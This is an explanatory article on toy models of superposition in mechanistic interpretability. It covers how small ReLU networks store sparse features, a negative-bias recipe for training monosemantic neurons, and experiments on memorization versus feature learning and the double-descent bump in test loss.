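# Anthropic's follow-up toy models of superposition: single-feature neurons, memorization and later experiments

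## What a toy model of superposition is, and what the follow-ups set out to test

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that researchers train on artificial data to study how networks store information. Such models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. The smallest of those parts, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a learned constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

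A feature is a recognizable property of a neural network's input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. A network would be fairly easy to interpret if every neuron represented one feature. Some neurons do respond to a single feature and are called monosemantic, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

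Polysemantic neurons make every step of interpreting a network harder. If a neuron fires for both dog snouts and car hoods, an observer who sees it fire cannot tell which is in the picture. The weight connecting it to a later neuron is just as ambiguous. Nobody can list what the network represents by going through its neurons one at a time, either. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cared most about that list, because a complete inventory of features would help show that a network will not carry out some harmful behavior.

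Their explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, an idea that earlier work had proposed and that they set out to demonstrate. A layer of m neurons is a space of m dimensions, which can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent far more than m features if it uses directions that are *almost* at right angles. Because these directions overlap, one active feature produces a false signal in the readout of another, which is called interference.

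Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends on feature sparsity, or how rarely each feature is active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colors. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each color as a weighted sum of those arrows. A dark red made of one-third red and nothing else lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. But if each color uses at most two of the arrows, every point represents only one color. Sparse features similarly make such overlaps rare in a network.

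### The 2022 model

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so nobody can check how it stores them. Elhage and colleagues got around this by making the features up. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. It is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

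h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. The network reads features out with the transpose, Wᵀ, so when feature i alone is fully on, the readout for feature j before the bias is the dot product Wⱼ·Wᵢ. These dot products are the entries of WᵀW. The diagonal entries give the strength with which the network stores each feature, and the off-diagonal entries give the interference between features. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

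With dense features, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, as a purely linear network would. With sparse features, it can store more features than it has dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' smallest demonstration, five features of unequal importance share two dimensions. The network stores two features at zero sparsity, four at 80 percent sparsity, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows, and all five at 90 percent, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, showed the same pattern. A control network without the ReLU did not store more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

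### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon represents five features as arrows of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, each feature's readout is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and feature 1's. That gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the two arrows on the far side. Adding a bias of −0.31 to each readout and applying the ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the other four.

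| Features switched on | Readouts of features 1 to 5 before the bias | After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU alone removes all negative interference, with no downside. It would let positive interference through, but the negative bias pushes that interference below zero, so the ReLU removes it too.

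Without the ReLU and the bias, the four false readouts in the first row add about 1.5 to the squared error, whereas leaving feature 1 out of the network would add only 1. A linear network therefore does better without superposition. With the ReLU, the false readouts add 0.19. With the bias as well, they add nothing, but the true feature then has a squared error of about 0.10.

Longer arrows can repair most of that last error. With all five arrows at a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the true feature comes out at 1 again. But weak signals are still lost, so a feature at strength 0.3 comes out as zero. Elhage and colleagues report a compromise in trained networks, which form pentagons with slightly negative biases and arrows somewhat longer than 1 to compensate.

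The third row of the table shows a failure. Features 1 and 3 are both on, but the network outputs zero for each and a nonzero value for feature 2, which is off. (With all five features fully on, the arrows cancel and the output is zero everywhere.) How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. At 90 percent sparsity, 59 percent of inputs have no active feature, 33 percent have exactly one, and 8 percent have two or more. As sparsity rises further, the loss on inputs with a single active feature comes to dominate training, and the pentagon does well on those inputs.

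The paper also put a number on how much room each feature gets. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the arrow Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1 and one of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon each feature scores 1/2.5, or 0.4, and five times 0.4 gives back the two dimensions available.

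### How the finding stands in 2026

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI easily reproduced the basic result from an early draft, using their own code. The two-dimensional cases are harder to train than the others. Gradient descent often stops in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

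The model has since become a standard test case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units to study inputs altered to fool a network. Superposition grows with sparsity in that version too. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the model to check a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, because the correct mechanisms are known.

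Theory now explains some of the experimental results. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active in an average input. At every width they tried, the network stored more features than it had dimensions. Networks above a critical width stored every feature, but narrower ones left some out entirely, even though all the features were statistically identical. The critical width grows roughly as Ē·log(n/Ē), where n is the total number of features and Ē is the average number active in an input.

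Guo and colleagues also argue briefly that a network should never stop at one feature per dimension in this setting. If a network with m features at right angles adds one more, pointing opposite to an existing one, the gain is proportional to the chance that the new feature is active, Ē/n. The loss arises only when both features in the pair are active, which has a chance of about (Ē/n)². For rare, independent features, the gain is therefore always larger than the loss. The 2022 paper expressed the hope that every model might have some regime free of superposition, but this argument implies that no such regime exists for data of this kind.

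A proof by Ivanitskiy and colleagues also supports the negative bias. They simplified the task so that features are either on or off and the network only has to identify which ones are on. They proved that with well-spread directions and a suitable bias, the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b) succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is at most of order d/log n, for d dimensions and n features. For the formula to succeed on every possible combination of active features, their number can be at most about √d in the best arrangements they analyze. In all these cases, the bias that works is close to the same small negative number for every feature.

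### A crowded layer and a polysemantic neuron

The follow-up experiments study both superposition and polysemanticity, which are easy to confuse. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, which holds more features than it has dimensions, while polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron.

The second idea does not apply to the main 2022 model, because its hidden layer h is linear. Rotating all the arrows together leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. The pentagon has no preferred orientation, so it is meaningless to ask what the first of its two hidden numbers responds to. The question makes sense only if something distinguishes the individual coordinates, as a ReLU on the hidden layer does.

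Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Two features can each be spread across the same two neurons, with their directions at right angles so that they do not interfere. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron.

In later parts of the paper, Elhage and colleagues added ReLU neurons to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as sparsity rose. But as they pointed out, copying an input does not require a nonlinear hidden layer, so training tended to bypass the nonlinearity, for instance through positive biases that kept the neurons in their linear range. They then trained a network with 100 features and 40 neurons to compute absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and again found polysemantic neurons once the features were sparse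 enough. In both experiments the neurons were the bottleneck, so neither could show what happens when the input is compressed but neurons are plentiful.

### The follow-ups and who made them

The other gap concerned the training data. Unlike real networks, which train on finite data, the 2022 networks received a fresh random input at every step, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorize.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, addressed the first gap. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and fed these to a separate layer of ReLU neurons whose size they could choose freely, usually 1,024. Training could not change the superposition in the input, so they could study what kind of neurons formed in the layer that received it. They found that networks with equal loss could differ greatly in how many monosemantic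 neurons they had, and that the starting value of the biases could steer training toward networks with more of them.

This is only loosely an Anthropic paper. Adam Jermyn, who designed the model and ran most of the experiments, was an independent researcher, and Evan Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Only Nicholas Schiefer worked at Anthropic, the AI company behind most of the 2022 paper, which Schiefer also co-wrote. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) still lists the work under research by other groups, although Jermyn co-wrote several notes in the same update. By October 2023, Jermyn was a core contributor to Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

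An all-Anthropic team addressed the second gap in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), published on January 5, 2023, less than four months after the original paper. They trained the ReLU output model on limited datasets, where it can store individual training examples instead of features. Jermyn, still independent, replicated the main experiment and found the same overall pattern, but with the transitions at different dataset sizes.

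Anthropic's later contributions are mostly short notes, published between 2023 and 2026 on its Transformer Circuits site. They apply the toy approach to other loss functions, to attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) and to the weights. The notes warrant more caution than the papers, since Anthropic asks readers in the May 2023 update to treat its notes as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

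## How to train a toy network whose neurons each respond to one feature

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether they could make a network's neurons monosemantic by changing only how they trained it. Their code is public, and the experiment has few components.

### The network, its tasks and the score

Each training example starts as a list f of 512 features, generated as in the 2022 model. Each feature is active with probability 1/64, so about eight are active at once. The network sees only the 64 numbers into which the fixed random matrix P compresses them:

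x = Pf

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

Here L₁ and L₂ are matrices of learned weights, b holds the biases, and h holds the outputs of 1,024 neurons.

In the main task, the feature decoder, the network has to recover f, and the loss is the squared difference ‖f − y‖². In the second task, the re-projector, it has to predict Qf, where Q is another fixed random matrix that compresses f to 64 numbers. In the absolute-value task, the network receives P(f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are two feature lists, and has to output the absolute value of each entry of f₁ − f₂.

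Each training step uses new examples, 8,192 of them for a network with 1,024 neurons. The optimizer is LAMB, which suits such large batches. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, falls along a cosine curve. Training continues well after the loss has leveled off.

To score neuron i, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's response hᵢ(Fⱼ) to each feature j:

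rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

A neuron's score is its strongest response divided by the sum of all its responses. The constant δ, 10⁻¹⁰, only prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature with 0.6 and to two others with 0.3 each scores 0.5, while a neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. This threshold is strict enough that a neuron with responses of 0.6 and 0.001 fails, with a score of 0.998.

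The score can mislead in two ways. A neuron that no single feature activates scores zero, as an extremely polysemantic neuron would. A neuron with a perfect score may still fire without its own feature when several others are active together, because the test activates only one feature at a time.

### Equal loss, different neurons

Decoders that differed only in learning rate had very different neurons but reached practically the same loss. (The paper's text calls the losses indistinguishable, though one figure caption mentions a slightly lower loss at higher rates.) At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the 512 features. Higher rates produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

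The loss curve therefore doesn't show whether a run has ended in a polysemantic solution. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to score the neurons to find out.

Jermyn and colleagues think, with little confidence, that these solutions are separate local minima. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss leveled off, but it mostly didn't. The number kept rising when some features were much rarer than others, and they suspect that those networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss.

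Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. This difference suggested a way to steer training.

### The negative-bias recipe

1. Give the weights random signs and a magnitude of about 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For 64 dimensions that is 1/8.
2. Give the biases small random values, then subtract 1 from each. No neuron fires at this point, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training cannot begin.
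3. Apply weight decay, which pulls a parameter toward zero a little at every step, to the biases alone. The main runs used a rate of 0.03. The biases creep upward until some neurons fire and start to learn.
4. Switch the decay off for the second half of training, so that the network settles into a minimum of the ordinary loss.

With this recipe, decoders became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tried, and their loss barely changed. The re-projector also had roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

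The exact starting bias matters little with ReLU neurons, as long as it is negative enough to outweigh the typical input to a neuron at the start of training. That input is about √ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature. At a frequency of 1/64, the typical input is 1/8, so a bias of −1 leaves a wide margin. Jermyn and colleagues varied the starting bias at five frequencies between 1/16 and 1/256. When the bias started below about −√ε, between 30 and 50 percent of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. Above that value, the number dropped quickly. The formula depends on how the paper scales its weights and inputs, so anyone who changes the scaling should measure the typical input first.

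A more standard way to get similar neurons is L1 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the neurons' total activation. The best network trained this way was about as monosemantic as one trained with the recipe, and its loss was similar or slightly higher. An L1 penalty hurts performance on the task if it is too strong and leaves neurons polysemantic if it is too weak. The recipe does not change the final loss function, but it needs a suitable decay rate. The two methods can be combined, although Anthropic later concluded that training for sparse activations does not work for language models.

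### When the recipe fails

Several of the failures are timing problems. As the biases rise from −1, they pass through a range in which monosemantic solutions can form. The network has to learn its features before the biases leave that range, and it can't if the decay is too fast.

This seems to be what happens in the absolute-value task, which is harder to learn. Even with 2,048 neurons and a starting bias of −1, several networks were largely polysemantic. Slower decay or a higher learning rate helped. In this task, the more monosemantic networks also had lower loss.

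Very rare features cause the same problem, because each appears so seldom in training that most of the negative bias has decayed before the network learns it. Slower decay helps here too, but it makes training longer.

Monosemanticity peaked at about 16 active features per example and then declined gradually. By about 128, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. The likely cause is that the input compresses the features into too few dimensions. To recover the active features exactly, a network needs a number of dimensions at least of order Ē·log(n/Ē), the same formula as for Guo and colleagues' critical width. When too many features are active, it can only estimate them.

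The nonlinear function matters too. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, dips below zero and reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75, which sets a natural scale for its inputs. In GeLU networks, monosemanticity peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, whereas any sufficiently negative bias works for ReLU networks. The initial weights also have to be small enough that a neuron's first inputs do not outweigh the bias.

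The recipe's effect on networks with fewer neurons than features is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. It claims that the recipe makes such networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss. But in its own comparison, the loss was unchanged only for networks of 16 to 128 neurons. At 256, 384 and 512 neurons, the networks trained with the recipe had slightly higher loss. They had lower loss only above 512, where neurons outnumber features.

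Extra neurons also require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random before training, whereas later weight-sparse transformers select their connections during training. Removing even a modest fraction of the connections raised the loss so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

### What the trained network computes

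Jermyn and colleagues also worked out how their most monosemantic decoders operate. They split the neurons by the sign of their bias and looked at what each group added to the output.

Most features have one monosemantic neuron. Its negative bias acts as a cutoff, so the neuron contributes nothing until the feature reaches a strength of about 0.4. A weaker signal is more likely to be interference. Above the cutoff, the output rises linearly but stays slightly below the true value, because there is always some chance that the feature is absent.

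One ReLU neuron can bend the output only once, and the cutoff requires that bend. A second neuron for the same feature adds another bend at about 0.8, so the output rises steeply between the two bends and follows the true value closely above the second. In a network trained on rarer features, with a frequency of 1/256, the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6. Interference is less common when features are rarer, so a weak signal is more reliable.

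Even these networks have some polysemantic neurons, which have positive biases. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 input dimensions had 33, 65 and 130 of them. Together, these neurons add a small, nearly linear correction of between 0.09 and 0.16 times the feature's strength. This raises the output slightly above zero for weak signals, which is right on average because some of those signals are real.

The size of the correction follows from the compression. The combined map from features to outputs behaves roughly like a projection onto 64 of 512 dimensions, which returns on average 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature. This value is in the middle of the measured range. The projection also explains why about 64 neurons are enough, though the authors do not know why there is usually one more.

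The researchers sorted the neurons in the highly polysemantic decoders, compared their response patterns and clamped individual neurons, but could not work out the algorithm the decoders use.

### Too few neurons or an unlucky start

Based on the experiments with different numbers of neurons, Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggested that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons for their task. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which Jermyn co-wrote, had described a similar constraint. It assigns each feature a capacity, similar to the dimensionality in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Total capacity is limited, so less important features may get only a share or none.

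A shortage of neurons cannot fully explain polysemanticity, though. At low learning rates, Jermyn and colleagues' decoders were largely polysemantic even with two neurons per feature.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed another way a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature. Random starting weights may happen to tie two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the link. An earlier report on the project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyzes this mechanism in a network much like the 2022 toy model. The network has no biases, training adds an L1 penalty on the hidden layer, and each input has only one active feature.

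Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish until only one neuron responds to each feature, usually the one that happened to respond to it most at the start.

In a layer of m neurons, two features land on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, so the neuron goes positive for one feature and negative for the other. The ReLU at the output then removes the interference, so training does not separate the features. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, roughly n²/(4m) neurons should end up polysemantic. With 256 features, that is 64 of 256 neurons, or 4 of 4,096. The experiments matched this estimate. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, so avoiding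 them by widening the layer requires a very wide layer.

A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If features sometimes occurred together, shared neurons would cause errors, and training might give each feature its own neuron. The authors agreed that the assumption matters but had not tested how much. They defended it as fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together.

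This exact mechanism cannot explain the polysemantic decoders, because their ReLU neurons never output negative values and so cannot represent a second feature that way. The difference also helps explain why L1 regularization seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments. L1 pushes each feature onto few neurons, but it does not by itself prevent two features from sharing a neuron.

The experiments all show that the path of training can determine whether a neuron responds to one feature or several, even when the network has plenty of neurons. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not reveal why it is polysemantic, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

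### Do monosemantic neurons cost performance?

Once the decoder had enough neurons, making them monosemantic did not hurt its performance. The evidence for larger networks is mixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, leaves open whether training should encourage or suppress monosemantic neurons.

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) argue for suppressing monosemantic (single-feature) neurons. They observed that neurons become less monosemantic as language models grow, and suspected that this helps the larger models. To test this, they trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters with a penalty on the 2 percent most monosemantic neurons in two middle layers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by roughly one percentage point, a relative gain of about 2 percent.

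That is weak evidence for a general drawback. The models received only a tenth of their usual training. On ARC-Challenge, one of the benchmarks, they all scored below 25 percent, which is about the score from guessing on four-choice questions. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did as well as the penalty in one of the six comparisons. The penalty also targets unusually strong deviations from a neuron's average output, which are only a stand-in for responding to a single feature.

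In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a setting in which specialized neurons help. They trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on data from up to 50 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct answer, without labels showing which cluster an example came from. In one test with 50 clusters and ReLU neurons, 22 percent of the active neurons specialized in one cluster, and nearly all of those responded mainly to that cluster.

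As the number of clusters grew, the networks needed far less data than methods that learn one representation for all clusters, and the authors proved such an advantage for a simplified case. But they did not compare the networks with equally good polysemantic ones. A neuron also passes their test if more than half of its activation energy comes from its own cluster, which is a much looser standard than a score of 0.999.

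Mixture-of-experts language models may provide more neurons without a matching rise in computation, which random thinning did not. These models contain many small blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well single neurons in 12 language models reveal 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or programming languages. Neurons in experts did consistently better than those in ordinary models, especially when a model ran a small share of its experts at a time. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model that uses 7 billion.

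Developers adopt this design because it performs well for the amount of computing it uses, so in this case cleaner neurons don't come with an obvious penalty. But the comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the researchers kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave them many more chances to find a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the model sent to it.

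Other changes to training can lower accuracy without making neurons more monosemantic. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the units of an image model on a grid and penalized differences between neighbors' weights. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 percent, while the average monosemanticity score stayed at about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

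Another approach is to train the network as usual and split its polysemantic neurons afterward. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) take the inputs that activate a neuron most and group them by which neurons in the previous layer caused the activation. They then replace the neuron with one subunit per group and divide its incoming weights among the subunits. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron's value before its nonlinearity, so the network's output does not change. In tests on image models, the subunits were more monosemantic than the original neurons. The drawback, as with the toy decoder, is that the network has more units.

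## How to tell whether a toy network has stored its data points or learned features

Unlike Jermyn and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues trained on a fixed set of T examples. They were thinking of language models that can recite text. Such a model could in principle use one neuron for each memorized passage, but this would be very inefficient. Superposition seemed a better way to store the passages, because two of them never occur at the same time and so can't interfere.

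### The setup

The network is the ReLU output model with two hidden dimensions (m = 2). Each example has 10,000 features, and each feature is zero 99.9 percent of the time, so about ten are active. Henighan and colleagues scale every example to length 1 and treat all features as equally important.

Training lasted 50,000 steps, each on the whole dataset. The optimizer was AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps, then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The long training, full batches and falling learning rate all seem to matter. In some experiments the team also kept the best of several runs, as Elhage and colleagues had done.

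These choices favor memorization. The features are so rare that two examples seldom share an active one, and giving the examples equal lengths makes them easier to store. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the task to get the most extreme version of the effect and needed careful tuning to produce it.

### Two plots and one number

The test uses two plots, one of the columns of W, which are the feature directions, and one of the training examples' hidden vectors, hᵢ = WXᵢ, where Xᵢ is example i. If the feature directions form a clean polygon and the hidden vectors look disordered, the network has learned features. If it is the other way round, the network has stored its data points.

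When the network is trained on few examples, the feature directions look randomly scattered, while the hidden vectors sit at the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example. The direction of each hidden vector is a data-point feature, which represents a single training example, whereas a generalizing feature recurs across examples. Henighan and colleagues proposed that networks overfit when they rely on data-point features, though they expected this theory to be too simple.

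To put a number on the pattern, they adapted the dimensionality formula from the 2022 paper, replacing feature directions with hidden vectors:

D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1. If the T examples form a regular polygon of radius r, the sum in the denominator is r²T/2, so every example has a dimensionality of 2/T (m/T with m = 2), which is 0.4 for five examples and 0.02 for 100. In small datasets the measured values followed this prediction, while the dimensionalities of the features stayed low.

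| | Feature directions | Hidden vectors of the examples | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data points | Messy scatter | Regular polygon with T corners | Examples m/T, features low |
| Learned features | Five in a pentagon, the rest near zero | Also a pentagon | Five features somewhat below 0.4, everything else low |

The second row is easy to misread. With large datasets, the hidden vectors also form a pentagon, because an example that contains one of the five stored features has a hidden vector that points in that feature's direction. Someone who plots only the hidden vectors could mistake the pentagon for five memorized examples.

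A messy plot is also ambiguous. In the memorizing regime, the points sometimes settle on two circles of different radii instead of one. A later Anthropic update called this a likely quirk of training in two dimensions, and reported that clean shapes can depend on how many features share the space and on how long training lasts.

### Why two dimensions can hold any number of examples

Henighan and colleagues state that this network can memorize any number of mutually perpendicular examples of length 1 if numerical precision is unlimited. The derivation below is a reconstruction, not the paper's own.

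Examples have no negative entries, so two of them can be at right angles only if they share no active features. If all the examples are at right angles to each other, each active feature belongs to exactly one example. The hidden vectors hₖ can then be equally spaced on a circle of radius r. If feature j has the active value xⱼ in example k, its direction is Wⱼ = xⱼhₖ and its bias is −xⱼ(r² − 1). Features that never occur have zero weights and biases. Because example k has length 1, the network maps it exactly to hₖ.

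Now feed in example i, whose hidden vector is at an angle θ from hₖ. Before the ReLU, the output for feature j is

xⱼ[1 − r²(1 − cos θ)]

If i and k are the same example, θ is zero and the output is exactly xⱼ. For any other example the output should be zero, and the ReLU ensures this as long as r²(1 − cos θ) is at least 1. The nearest neighbors on the circle are the hardest case, at an angle of 2π/T, so the squared radius has to be at least

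r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T))

The squared radius is about 1.4 for five examples, 46 for 30 and 507 for 100. The radius itself grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of examples, and the weights have to grow with it. Precision also becomes a problem, because with 100 examples the readout before the bias is 507xⱼ for the right example and 506xⱼ for its neighbors, and the bias has to separate the two.

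In the trained networks, the vectors were longest at around 30 examples. This suggests that the larger polygons reproduced their examples only approximately.

### The pentagon and the bump in test loss

With large datasets, the network learns five real features, arranges them in a pentagon and largely ignores the other 9,995. Each of the five scores somewhat less than the expected 0.4, probably because the many tiny vectors for the other features add up in the denominator.

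Between the two regimes, neither plot was clean, and the loss on new examples formed a bump. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random datasets at each size to check that it wasn't a fluke. They compared it to double descent, in which test loss gets worse and then better as the data or the model grows. Double descent often involves wrong labels in the training data, but here the target is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the effect to compression, since two numbers can't represent 10,000 features without error.

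The bump is small in absolute terms, with a loss of about 1.01 in the middle regime. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1. Five features out of 10,000 account for 0.05 percent of the average example, so even the generalizing network can barely get below 1. The experiment clearly shows which directions a network has learned, but it's a poor model of how much a network gains by generalizing.

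The team varied the number of training examples (T) and the number of hidden dimensions (m) together to check that the bump in test loss was not specific to two dimensions. They trained four networks for each combination. In some regions more data made the test loss worse, and in others a larger hidden layer did. Training was much more consistent above three hidden dimensions. With four hidden dimensions, lower weight decay or longer training made the bump larger, and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it.

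### Two replications

Jermyn's replication showed the same three regimes, but the numbers were far apart.

| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing regime ends | T of about 700 | T of about 100 |
| Generalizing regime begins | T of about 5,000 | T of about 20,000 |
| Highest test loss in between | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Jermyn's largest biases were also about three times as large. Neither side found the cause. The original team suspected a difference in some training setting but was not very concerned, because it cared more about whether the transition happens than where. A rerun of the experiment should therefore reproduce the shapes in the plots, but not necessarily the dataset sizes.

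Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as frequent. The bump appeared again, at datasets a tenth the size. It also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Anthropic pointed out that in some of his networks the data points are shifted away from zero so that the ReLU does not cut them off. The polygon's center may then be far from the origin, so the dimensionality formula, which measures from the origin, has to be applied more carefully.

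### What sets the transition

Jermyn also tested two explanations for the dataset size at which features appear. One was that the network runs out of room for data points, for instance because weight decay limits the size of the weights. If so, stronger weight decay should make features appear at a smaller dataset size, but it made no difference.

The other explanation is that each feature has to appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish the features. The transition should then depend on the expected number of appearances per feature, T(1 − S), where T is the number of training examples and S is the sparsity. Networks trained at very different sparsities did switch from storing data points to learning features at about the same value, roughly ten appearances per feature. For features that are active 0.1 percent of the time, that takes about 10,000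 examples.

Ten is a rough figure. The transitions in the table correspond to 5 and 20 sightings, and with more hidden dimensions the curves for different sparsities lined up less well.

### Repeated examples

Real datasets contain duplicates, so Jermyn also repeated individual examples. Two or three copies changed nothing. In a dataset of 30,000, an example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features in the pentagon. With more than five such examples, the network stored five of them and no features.

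Comparing the benefit of learning a feature with that of memorizing an example gives a rough estimate of how many copies memorization takes. A feature of typical strength A occurs in T(1 − S) examples, so learning it reduces the total loss by about A·T(1 − S). An example contains about N(1 − S) active features, where N is the total number of features, so memorizing an example that appears R times reduces the loss by about R·N·A(1 − S). Memorizing therefore reduces the loss more when R is greater than about T/N, regardless of sparsity.

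In Jermyn's noisy data, networks needed about 0.4·T/N copies of an example to memorize it when T/N was large, but more than T/N copies when T/N was small. A repeated example counted as memorized if it ranked in the top 0.1 percent by dimensionality, which is a crude test.

Duplication also affects memorization in language models, though not in all cases. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces how training updates affect memorized text in the Pythia models. For sequences with many copies, weight decay and the rest of the training data pushed more strongly against memorization, so repetition seems to prevent forgetting. These pressures were weaker for some rare sequences, which the models memorized without much repetition. Jermyn's threshold doesn't account for that difference because it treats all examples alike.

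### The 2023 correction

The messy middle regime worried the researchers because it might have been a real exception to the idea that networks store features as overlapping directions. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan revisited it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, where they trained with a range of learning rates and found that much of the mess came from failed optimization.

The memorizing solution has the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, the generalizing solution has lower loss, and the switch between them is abrupt. Below about 1,000 examples, the network can store each one individually. The note attributes this to the examples probably all being at right angles to each other. That is true of 99 percent of pairs but not of a whole dataset, since each of 1,000 examples shares an active feature with about ten others. Between 1,000 and 500,000 examples,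 overlaps between examples prevent exact memorization, and the network increasingly stores clusters of examples that have features in common.

In 500,000 examples, each feature appears about 500 times. The correction therefore suggests that Jermyn's ten sightings mark the point where ordinary training starts to find the generalizing solution, long before that solution has the lowest training loss. As with the polysemantic decoders, the outcome depends on which minimum training reaches. This would also explain why some of Jermyn's networks, trained on 10,000 examples, briefly learned features and then lost them.

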